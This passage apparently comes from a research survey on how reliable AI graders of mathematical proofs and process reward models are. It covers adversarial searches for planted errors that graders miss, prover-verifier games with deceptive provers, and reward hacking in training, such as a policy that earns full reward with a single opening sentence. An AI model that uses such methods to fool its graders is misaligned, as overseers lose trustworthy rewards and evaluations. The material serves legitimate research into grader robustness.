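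Shabadi and colleagues ran all of this once with GPT-5.6-sol and once with Claude Opus 5, with each model editing against graders of its own kind. They used 80 documents in four collections. Half of each collection served for the search and half for the test:

- **Competition solutions:** 40 olympiad-style solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B.
- **Course notes:** 20 long extracts from graduate courses at MIT.
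- **OpenAI manuscripts:** 10 chapters of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science.
- **Research papers:** 10 papers by mathematicians, two from each of five fields.

### Miss rates with and without the lessons

The lessons multiplied the overall miss rate by 1.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.5 for Claude Opus 5. The effect varied between collections. On competition solutions, for instance, only two of GPT-5.6-sol's guided errors were missed in any of their three reviews.

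These ratios probably understate what a search can do. The unguided editor was already told to make its error hard to notice, so the ratios compare the guided editor with one that was trying to hide its errors, not with a fixed list of errors. The guided editor had only general advice and one attempt, whereas a search on the test proofs themselves could have kept revising its errors.

The ratio may be larger for Claude because its graders have weaknesses that are easier to exploit, or because it is better at following written advice when it edits. The same model did both the editing and the grading, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

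The next table combines guided and unguided errors. Some entries are ranges or lower bounds because they are calculated from counts for individual subjects.

| Collection | Test documents | Reviews by GPT-5.6-sol that missed the error | Reviews by Claude Opus 5 that missed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition solutions | 20 | very few | 5–6% |
| Course notes | 10 | 12% | 19–26% |
| OpenAI manuscripts | 5 | at least 17% | about 20% |
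| Research papers | 5 | 27–33% | about 27% |

Both models missed far more errors in research mathematics than in competition solutions. The competition solutions are much shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Length is a poor explanation for the differences among the other three collections, whose documents all average about 10,000 words.

Five papers, one per field, are a small basis for a claim about research mathematics. The results vary so much between papers that replacing one or two could have changed the overall rate a great deal. GPT-5.6-sol graders missed the error in 19 of about 30 reviews of the paper in algebra and number theory, and in none of the reviews of the analysis paper. Claude Opus 5 graders missed the error in only three reviews of the same algebra paper, but in 15 reviews of the paper on probability and combinatorics. The two models were given different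 errors, so these counts are not a direct comparison of their skill.

A miss in this test also does not always mean that the grader would have rewarded the proof. GPT-5.6-sol reported an average of six other errors in each review of a research paper, and slightly more when it missed the planted one. If those reports led it to reject the paper, a policy would have gained nothing from the missed error. The OpenAI manuscripts are more worrying because most reviews that missed the planted error reported no errors at all. A grader used as a reward would presumably have passed those proofs.

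Shabadi and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these graders or test whether changing a grader's prompt in response to the lessons makes it more reliable.

### The errors that escape

The record of failed attempts shows that the graders reliably caught contradictions within a proof, reversed inequalities, sign errors, deleted cases and false claims about well-known mathematical objects. A grader can find most of these by redoing a calculation or recalling a standard fact.

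Many of these errors are also obvious choices for a fixed list, such as the deleted case and the sign slip in the proof about divisibility by 3. A grader with serious weaknesses elsewhere could have an excellent detection rate on a test built from such errors.

The errors that graders missed were more specific to the field. In the OpenAI manuscripts, six of the ten successful errors in the GPT-5.6-sol test gave an approximation more precision than the argument supported. In the research papers, Claude Opus 5 most consistently missed cases where the editor had replaced an exact condition with a similar but weaker one. To notice the change, the grader has to think of an object that satisfies the weaker condition but not the original, and nothing in the text prompts it to look for one.

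In both cases, the surrounding proof still reads well because the editor carries each error through the later steps. Proofs with errors from a fixed list can read well too, if the experimenter edits carefully. But a list written before the test, such as the five categories that Saldivar and Slivinski applied across 15 subjects, is unlikely to include an error that makes sense in only one branch of mathematics.

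A grader can also miss errors in unfamiliar material, even when nobody searched for errors that would fool it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a standard grader that caught eight of ten invalid research-level proofs. The difficult ones presented false specialist claims in a rigorous-looking argument, and the model did not know the subject well enough to question them.

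Smaller edits do not seem to make errors harder to catch. Across the three collections of longer documents, the median edit was 14 characters for errors that at least one GPT-5.6-sol grader missed and 13 for errors that all three caught. The missed and caught errors also did not clearly differ in how many later lines depended on them.

### Whether a different grader misses the same errors

If adversarial errors fool only the model they were built against, replacing the grader is an easy defence. Shabadi and colleagues tested whether they do by giving the other model the ten guided errors in each collection that had escaped the most reviews.

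| Collection | Claude Opus 5's errors missed by GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-sol's errors missed by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition solutions | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Course notes | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| OpenAI manuscripts | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Research papers | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 22 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Errors built against Claude Opus 5 transferred well to GPT-5.6-sol, which missed 70% of them in the research papers but only about 30% of the errors in its own test on those papers.

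The evidence for transfer in the other direction is weak. Claude Opus 5 missed two of the ten research-paper errors that had worked best against GPT-5.6-sol, which is no worse than its record on its own errors. The only sign of a shared weakness is in the OpenAI manuscripts, where it missed five errors out of ten, compared with a usual rate of about 20%.

The difference may be because Claude Opus 5 spent longer reading, and errors missed in a longer review may be harder for any grader to find. At the same nominal effort setting, Claude Opus 5 averaged 13 minutes per review of an OpenAI manuscript, while GPT-5.6-sol averaged five and a half.

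The selection also included errors that had not fooled any of the original graders. These made up eight of the ten GPT-5.6-sol competition errors sent to Claude, because so few of that model's competition errors had worked, and three of the ten Claude errors from the OpenAI manuscripts.

Research on other tasks gives more reason to expect shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, a system built specifically for such judgments. That study could not rule out that the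 judges shared a reasonable reading of the rubric while the human raters followed unstated conventions.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looked at 11,015 wrong answers to competition-style mathematics questions that eight language-model judges had assessed. A third of these answers fooled at least six of the judges. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so if the judges had erred independently, only about 15% of the answers would have fooled six or more. Some wrong answers evidently convince nearly every judge. The questions were short, though, and errors in long proofs may not behave the same way.

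Selecting test items that one model finds hard usually makes the test harder for other models too, but not by equal amounts. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the examples that a chosen model found easy from four tests of language understanding. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, all models scored above chance but none above 45%. The drop was especially large for models built from the same base model as the filtering model, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model.

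Ranking proof graders on errors built against one of them would have the same problem. A fairer comparison would use errors searched for against each grader separately, with the same number of attempts, or a pool of errors found against all of them.

### More reasoning effort

Shabadi and colleagues also tested the graders at higher effort. For each model, they took 12 guided errors from the OpenAI manuscripts and the research papers that graders had missed at medium effort, and had the same model review each one once at a higher setting.

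GPT-5.6-sol still missed roughly half of the errors, including all those that had worked best. Claude Opus 5 caught none of the 12 it was given, though two of its calls reached their output limit before giving a result.

The errors that GPT-5.6-sol recovered are weak evidence that reasoning helped, because some would be recovered by luck. Suppose a medium-effort grader misses a certain error 70% of the time. Three such graders will all miss it about a third of the time, and it may then enter the set of hard errors. But a fourth grader at the same effort would still catch it 30% of the time. The experiment has no fresh medium-effort reviews of the same errors for comparison.

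Luck cannot explain the Claude result in the same way. All three original graders had missed every one of its selected errors, and the high-effort reviews missed them again. Even counting only the ten completed reviews, missing them all would be unlikely if the true detection rate on such errors were above about 26%. More reasoning therefore did little to help catch these errors. It could still help with ordinary errors, which this test did not include.

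### Doubtful labels among the missed errors

The same model filled every role, including that of the checker, which decided whether each review had named the error. The checker's task is at least easier than the grader's, because the checker is given the explanation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that could not locate a mistake could often correct it once told where it was.

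Mistakes by the checker are nevertheless more serious after a search than before it. If the checker wrongly confirms a harmless edit, the grader cannot find the supposed error, and the search counts this as a success. Suppose that 2% of confirmed edits are harmless and that graders miss 10% of the genuine errors. Harmless edits would then make up

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 17\%$$

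of all the misses. If only 3% of genuine errors escape three reviews in a row, about 40% of the errors that do so would be harmless. A small labelling error in the whole set can become a large one among the most successful errors, which are the ones that researchers are most likely to study and reuse.

Phang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their language tests. After filtering, the remaining examples included an unusually large share that human annotators disagreed about. This effect need not ruin a test. Human reviewers rejected few of the sampled errors from Xi and colleagues, and when they did, it was mostly because the edit restated assumptions or limitations already in the paper. But people should still read the most successful errors before concluding that the grader was wrong.

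A flaw in the original proof matters less for the miss rate, since a grader gets credit only for naming the planted error. The research papers had no Lean proofs, so Shabadi and colleagues relied on journal publication or the authors' track record to judge whether the original proofs were correct.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a grader misses error $x$ in a single review, and let $p(x)$ be the share of flawed proofs from some source that contain $x$, assuming one error per proof. The average-case miss rate for that source is the average of $q(x)$ weighted by $p(x)$.

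The worst-case miss rate is the largest value of $q(x)$ among the errors considered. It does not depend on how common each error is.

For example, suppose a grader has a blind spot: it always misses one particular error in 50, and it misses each of the others 3% of the time. Its average miss rate is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.03$, or about 5%. Now suppose an editor keeps trying errors from the same source until one escapes three reviews. A blind-spot error always escapes all three, while any other error has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of doing so. The editor will need about 50 attempts on average, and nearly every error it keeps will come from the blind spot. On a test made of these errors, the grader's miss rate would be close to 100%, even though it misses only about 5% of errors from the original source.

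The repeated reviews are essential. With only one review per error, an editor making 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success against a grader that missed each error at random 5% of the time. The editor could infer almost nothing from such a success about how the grader would treat the same error again.

The misses reported by Shabadi and colleagues reflect both chance and persistent blind spots. In the three collections of longer documents, GPT-5.6-sol graders missed the injected error in at least 17% of reviews. If every review had the same independent chance of a miss, at least 43% of the errors would have escaped one or more of their three reviews. Only 55 of 192 (29%) did, because the misses were concentrated on fewer errors. Those 55 errors escaped an average of at least 1.8 of their three reviews.

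Selecting the highest-scoring attempt from a large batch is a milder form of search that also depends on the grader's extremes. Iyengar shows mathematically that as the batch grows, the average accuracy of accepted answers matters less and the accuracy of the very highest-scoring answers matters more. When one scoring system was used for selection, 86–93% of the selected answers were correct on competition-style mathematics, but only about 43% were correct on graduate-level science questions. Selecting with a single call to a judge achieved 46–49% on the science questions.

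Software testers face this problem in fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs to try to make another program fail. Many fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. *STADS* (2018) calls the resulting distortion adaptive sampling bias and reports that it was largest early in a run, when discoveries came quickly. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests a correction from ecology, where researchers who look for animals near earlier sightings give less weight to places they were more likely to visit.

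For a grader, a correction of this kind would weight each error by how common it is in the policy's proofs compared with the search. If the search produces error $x_i$ with probability $s(x_i)$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the corrected estimate from $n$ errors is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,m_i.$$

An error that is 100 times as common in the search as in the policy's proofs would count for a hundredth of a miss. In practice, researchers don't know either probability with any precision, and $s(x_i)$ changes whenever the editor reads another report. Grading a random sample of the policy's own proofs is a much simpler way to estimate the average.

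Random samples may contain no examples of a rare blind spot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to address this problem for harmful model outputs by estimating how likely each sampled query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolating to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. This relies on future queries resembling the sampled ones, whereas a direct search relies on the errors it finds being relevant to real use. The paper recommends weighing these assumptions against each other.

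A search also gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because it covers only the errors that its editor can make. In Shabadi and colleagues' search, the editor made local edits to sound proofs. A grader could reject thousands of these edited proofs and still be easy to fool with a proof that uses a wrong strategy.

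## Training an error generator and a grader together

In the search by Shabadi and colleagues, the editing model received new advice but its weights stayed the same. The graders that were fine-tuned on TROJAN's damaged solutions learned from a set of errors that did not change during training. Other methods train an error generator and a grader against each other. The generator earns reward for writing errors that the grader misses, and the grader earns reward for catching them. As the grader improves, the generator has to find new errors, so the training data keeps changing.

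If this works, the generator finds a grader's weaknesses before a policy does, and training removes them. But each generated error must be checked to confirm that it really is an error, and every available method of checking makes mistakes.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used an early version of this game on grade-school word problems. A language model called the prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In both roles, it earns reward for solutions that the grader rates as convincing, but the answer must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the deceptive role. An answer counts as correct if it matches the known final answer.

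In each round, the researchers first train a fresh copy of the grader on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by current and earlier provers, then train the prover against that grader. In early rounds, deceptive solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones had subtler flaws, such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation.

The grader was much smaller than the prover, typically trained with about a thousandth as much compute. When the two were the same size, the grader did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a grader that resembles it.

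The aim was to produce solutions that people could check easily, and people with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work. But the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss of accuracy by training a solver for accuracy and then a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. In their small experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

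Some later work uses only part of the game. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a model corrupts its own reasoning and learns to recover, which trains a solver rather than a grader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests provers that are told to defend a wrong answer but not trained to do so. They fooled a smaller model on 6.1% of science questions, or 9.1% when also told that the other model was smaller and to keep up a convincing defence. A prover trained against that model might fool it much more often.

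### Games over single steps

A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains an error, but not where. In *SPC* (short for "self-play critic"), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the generator and grader compete over single steps. The generator receives a problem, the beginning of a solution and one correct step, which it rewrites to contain a subtle error. The grader, which they call a critic, then judges the rewritten step. Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

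The researchers first trained the generator using PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions in which people labelled each step. They took pairs of correct and incorrect steps that continued the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 described how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, using five types of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, wrong rules and wrong approach.

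To check whether an altered step is wrong, another model completes the solution several times from that step and several times from the original. The altered step counts as wrong if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do. The generator's reward is +1 if its step counts as wrong and the critic accepts it as correct, and −1 otherwise. The critic's reward is +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for an incorrect one.

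Two rounds of this raised the critic's average accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels. On two other human-labelled sets, Chen and colleagues report results for wrong and sound steps separately:

| Test set | Wrong steps caught, before → after | Sound steps rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74% → 77% | 32% → 25% |
| DeltaBench | 64% → 53% | 54% → 32% |

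DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. On this benchmark, the critic became better at telling sound steps from wrong ones, as the gap between its detection and false alarm rates grew from 10 to 21 percentage points. But it also became more lenient, and its miss rate rose from 36% to 47%. The average score improved even though the critic would reward more of the benchmark's errors than before.

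The generator and critic also need to be evenly matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from that pairing to the training set lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers got their best result by pairing the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which trains a detector of unsupported claims, found that the updated generator's output soon did little to improve the detector, so that method also needed repeated rounds.

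Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, update the two models in much shorter turns. Their method, APRM, trains a process reward model alongside a generator that alters steps in the reference solutions to competition problems. The payoffs are:

| Generator's step | Grader's verdict | Generator's payoff | Grader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | +1 | −1 |
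| wrong | wrong | 0 | +1 |
| still correct | correct | −1 | +1 |
| still correct | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator scores lower when its edit leaves a step correct than when the grader catches its error, which discourages harmless edits. One model takes five training updates while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Half of the grader's examples are reference steps, and the other half are errors from the current and earlier versions of the generator. Including the older errors keeps the grader from forgetting how to catch them after the generator stops producing them.

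Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither model can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They do not claim that training reaches it. Even at the equilibrium, the grader would only be the best response to one generator, according to one set of labels, and could still miss errors that the generator never writes.

### Who decides that a step is wrong

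The label on each generated step is the weak point of all these methods. Labelling is easiest in prover-verifier games, because a wrong final answer guarantees a flaw somewhere in the solution, but some solutions labelled correct will still contain errors.

The success-rate test of Chen and colleagues can mislabel steps in both directions. Suppose a problem asks for the remainder when $(3k-1)^2$ is divided by 3, and the generator repeats the sign slip from the earlier proof, writing $(3k-1)^2 = 9k^2+6k+1$. The remainder is still 1, so completions can reach the right answer, and the test then does not count the step as wrong. A model may also bypass or correct an altered step, as examples in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrate.

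Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The original step groups them into 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The generator replaces this with "add the numbers one at a time, starting with 1 + 2 = 3". The new step is correct, but a weak model may make a mistake somewhere in the long calculation on every attempt, and the test would then label the step as wrong. A correct step can also be labeled wrong by chance. If a model succeeds from some step 20% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about one time in six.

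*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared success-rate labels with human ones, counting a step as correct if any completion from it reached the right answer. The labels agreed with the human ones only 61–67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the completions. When the larger of two judge models discarded completions that explicitly corrected the step, agreement rose to 67–71%. The labels in the self-play game are probably better, because the 75% requirement excludes problems that the completing model can't usually solve, but the requirement doesn't address errors that the model repairs.

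Using a stronger model for the completions reduces the number of sound steps labelled wrong, but may increase the number of flawed steps labelled sound. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found that sound steps were labelled wrong mainly on problems that were hard for the completing model. With the more capable of two models, flawed steps labelled sound were concentrated on problems that it usually solved, because it could recover from errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures on one mathematics test, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that graders trained on labels from completions were significantly worse at locating errors than one trained on human labels.

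APRM compares the altered step with the reference step instead. A program that uses no language model checks that the two texts are similar but not identical, then compares their formulas, numbers and variables. It is also meant to check for illegal algebra, inconsistent units and unmet theorem conditions. The paper doesn't make clear how the program combines these checks, but comparing a step with a single reference has problems however they are combined.

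For example, suppose the reference step is $(3k-1)^2 = 3(3k^2-2k)+1$ and the generator writes $(3k+2)^2 = 3(3k^2+4k+1)+1$. Both steps cover the second case equally well, but the formulas are not equal for the same $k$, so a program that relies on comparing them would mark the new step wrong.

The opposite mistake can happen when the generator removes a condition. If the reference says "$ax = bx$ and $x \neq 0$, so $a = b$" and the generator drops "$x \neq 0$", the main equations are unchanged, so the program has to work out from the rest of the problem that $x$ might be zero to recognise the error.

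The payoffs turn the program's blind spots into blind spots in the training data. Let $w$ be the probability that the program recognises a certain kind of error as wrong, and $\mu$ the probability that the grader misses it. The generator's average payoff for writing it is

$$w\mu - (1-w).$$

If $w$ is below one half, this is negative even when the grader misses the error every time. The generator would get a higher reward of 0 by writing an obvious error and being caught. It therefore learns to avoid errors that the program cannot recognise, and the grader gets little practice at catching them.

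The errors that APRM's grader still missed fit this explanation. It accepted one solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term, and another that applied Jensen's inequality to a function that was not concave throughout the range. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator may have been too small to write errors about theorem conditions. The program may also have been unable to recognise such errors, which would have trained the generator not to write them.

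Sound steps labelled wrong cause a different problem. When the grader correctly accepts one, the generator earns +1 as if the grader had missed a real error. Suppose 5% of the steps labelled wrong are sound, and the grader accepts 95% of those. If it misses 10% of the real errors, a third of the generator's wins come from bad labels. If the grader improves until it misses only 2%, the share rises to 71%. The generator then learns mostly to exploit the labels, and the grader learns to reject correct mathematics. The published results do not show this happening, since the self-play critic's false alarm rate fell on both test sets in the table above, but that critic had only two rounds of training.

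Formal proofs avoid the problem. In *GAR* (2025), one model composes theorems that are hard for another to prove, and Lean checks the proofs. Natural-language proofs have to be checked by people or other models. When Kong and colleagues trained their grader by reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B scored its reports from 0 for the wrong verdict to 1 for an exact match. Scoring reports is easier than grading proofs, but GPT-OSS-120B had accepted most of the flawed proofs in their benchmark, so a generator trained against it could be rewarded for exploiting its mistakes.

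### Whether the errors resemble a solver's

Training selects both the generator's errors and policy-found errors because the grader misses them, which is not true of errors on a fixed list. But the generator sees a correct step and has to spoil it, while the policy makes mistakes as it looks for a step that works. Chen and colleagues also choose the step to spoil at random, and Wu and colleagues had found randomly placed errors a poor substitute for a model's own.

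The generator's reward also does not depend on how likely a solver is to make the same error. Starting from PRM800K probably helps, because its incorrect steps came from models trying to solve problems. A penalty for drifting from the starting model then keeps the generator's errors somewhat close to those steps. APRM's generator also has a drift penalty, but it starts from a general-purpose model, so the penalty does not tie it to natural errors.

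Juneja and colleagues illustrate how their generator changed with a problem about rolling a die twice. Early in training, it claimed that the die had three odd numbers and listed only two. Later it calculated the chance of the desired result after an odd first roll (2/6) and after an even one (1/6), then averaged them to get 1/4. Since an even first roll is twice as likely, the correct calculation is

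$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{9}.$$

A student or a model could easily make that mistake. But this is only one example, and the later step shares so little text with the original that the paper's similarity rule should have excluded it.

Tests on natural errors give better evidence. The solutions in ProcessBench came from 12 models that were trying to solve the problems, so the self-play critic's improvement there shows that practice on generated errors carries over to natural ones. The higher miss rate on DeltaBench shows that the benefit did not extend to catching errors in longer reasoning.

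A grader can also learn to recognise the generator's style instead of its errors. Half of APRM's training examples are reference steps and the rest are errors written by Llama, so the grader could identify the errors by their wording. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they tried a reward that put more weight on playing the assigned role. The number of steps the deceptive prover needed to fool the grader no longer rose steadily from round to round, possibly because the helpful and deceptive provers had developed distinct styles that the grader could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

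Another option is to let the generator attempt the task normally. Shao and colleagues train a model to write full proofs that earn high marks, so errors arise without being requested. They found that when this model also assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the separate grader found flaws. Outside mathematics, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and a second model to recognise the resulting answers. In both cases, the flaws come from pursuing a high score, as they would in ordinary training.

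### What the reported gains measure

Juneja and colleagues mainly tested APRM by using its grader to guide other models, which could try each step up to five times. They report that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing grader, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a benchmark unlike the training data.

The scores in the paper's main table support smaller gains than the headline suggests. The average gain over the four solvers and five benchmarks is 2.3 points. The gain on JEEBench is 3.1 points, and the figure of 5.3 is closer to the gain on OlympiadBench (5.2). On MATH500, the benchmark most like the training data, APRM did 0.9 points worse than the competing grader. The method still seems to help on less familiar problems.

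Chen and colleagues also used their critic to guide solvers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 87.7% to 92.3% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. On the harder AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 14.4% to 17.7%, but the distilled model fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

Choosing among a few attempts is a mild test of a grader, because the solver never learns from the grader's mistakes.

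Juneja and colleagues ran one experiment in which they used GRPO to train the solver, Gemma-3-12B, on the grader's scores. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 86.8% with APRM, 83.0% with the competing grader and 80.0% with a reward for final answers alone. This is good evidence that the grader's scores were useful, but the runs with graders also rewarded correct final answers, which limits how much reward a solver can get from bad reasoning. Final-answer accuracy also does not show whether the solver learned to write flawed steps that the grader accepts.

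The reward gives some reason to worry about this because it was the sum of the grader's probabilities over all steps. A policy could gain by adding steps even if the grader judged every one of them sensibly. For example, 20 doubtful steps scored at 0.6 each would give a reward of 12, while 10 good steps scored at 0.9 each would give only 9.

Kirchner and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of resistance, freezing the graders from successive rounds and training new provers to attack them. Two attacks rewarded the provers for convincing wrong answers. The third rewarded them only for the grader's score, as ordinary training would, and counted as successful once their accuracy fell below 20%. Later graders generally took longer to exploit. After the initial round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against graders with a hundredth of the prover's compute.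 Two of the three still worked against graders with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round of training.

When the researchers trained graders only on solutions from provers that pursued a high score, the graders became harder for those provers to exploit. This training only sometimes made the graders more resistant to deliberately deceptive provers.

Studies of general chat models provide similar evidence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained policies using reward models with and without adversarial training. The policies trained with the adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

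Nearly all the mathematical results concern short solutions with known answers, and the labelling methods depend on this. A full proof often has no final answer to check completions against, so another grader would have to judge them. A proof that takes a different route from the reference proof may have no matching steps to compare, even if it is valid.

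## What happens to graders during training

A planted-error test measures a grader on text that already exists. Once training begins, the policy changes what it writes in response to the grader's marks. To find out whether the grader still works, researchers need a second measure of correctness that does not affect the reward. If the marks rise while the second measure stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting the grader.

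Nearly all published training runs of this kind use short problems with known answers, because a program can check the answers as often as needed. The clearest evidence therefore comes from graders whose task is easier than judging a proof.

### Two reward models tested in three ways

*Reward Under Attack* tests three process reward models, first with planted changes, then with a search for text that inflates their scores, and then in GRPO training. The models are Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM.

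The two families combine their step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ differently. Skywork estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its reward is the last estimate, $r_n$. Qwen looks for the first wrong step, and its reward is the lowest score, $\min_i r_i$.

The researchers built a benchmark of planted changes called PRM-BiasBench. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of change to problems and solutions from ProcessBench, then checked that each change had the intended effect. The table shows the average change in reward for the two 7-billion-parameter models. A good grader's reward should barely move for the first four kinds of change and should move a lot for most of the others.

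| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Wording reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the problem but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Problem swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
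| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen looks like the better grader here. It penalised mismatched numbers almost twice as heavily as Skywork and false assumptions five times as heavily. Its reward for a solution with a false assumption tended to either drop sharply or barely change, so Qwen still missed some false assumptions completely. The row for swapped problems is a poor basis for comparing the two graders because it does not match the paper's plots, in which Skywork reacted far more strongly than Qwen.

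The researchers then searched for strings of tokens (words and word fragments) that raise a flawed solution's reward. The search uses the reward model's gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. They optimised the strings on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems and tested them on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The optimised strings consisted largely of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average reward on the AIME 2025 solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

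After these two tests, a developer would probably have chosen Qwen. In the last test, the researchers used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems, with the reward model's score as the only reward. With Qwen as the reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

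That sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score is high. A real attempt at the problem would add more steps, which could lower the reward but not raise it. This scoring rule made Qwen easy to exploit here, but *Reward Under Attack* also uses it to explain why Qwen resisted the token search, where raising the score of one step does not help while another stays low.

The planted changes could not have revealed this weakness directly, because they all left a full solution in place. The last row of the table comes closest to a warning. Qwen reacted strongly when a solution contradicted the problem, but removing the problem altogether caused a drop of only 0.07.

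The run with the smaller Skywork model also failed. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. This policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.25 before training and 0.64 after it, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.47. So style accounted for

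$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The rest survived rephrasing, but it can't have come from solving many more problems, since accuracy was so low.

Rephrasing had lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02 on ordinary solutions, but it lowered the score by 0.17 on the trained policy's solutions. A grader can therefore appear insensitive to style on average and still respond to particular phrasings that are rare in ordinary solutions but that training can find. Model size may explain part of the difference, because the tests with planted changes used the larger Skywork model and the GRPO run used the smaller one. For Qwen, all three tests used the same model.

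The small policy and tiny training set also limit what the experiment can show. The policy could solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning reward with correct solutions, and a stronger policy might have behaved differently. The results show that a reward model can do well on planted changes and still fail in training, but not how often this happens.

Other reward models have had similar problems. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which policies either padded solutions with correct but needless steps or wrote extremely few steps, without getting more answers right. The scoring rule could explain which problem occurs, because a summed reward like APRM's favours long solutions, whereas taking the lowest score favours short ones.

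### An answer checker that improved and then failed

A grader can also become both more accurate and easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied models that compare a policy's final answer with a stored one. In their training runs, a rule-based program checked each answer first, and a model then rechecked the answers the program rejected. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-4o judge samples of its answers as an independent measure of correctness.

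The researchers fine-tuned one checker themselves, starting with a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73. Its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

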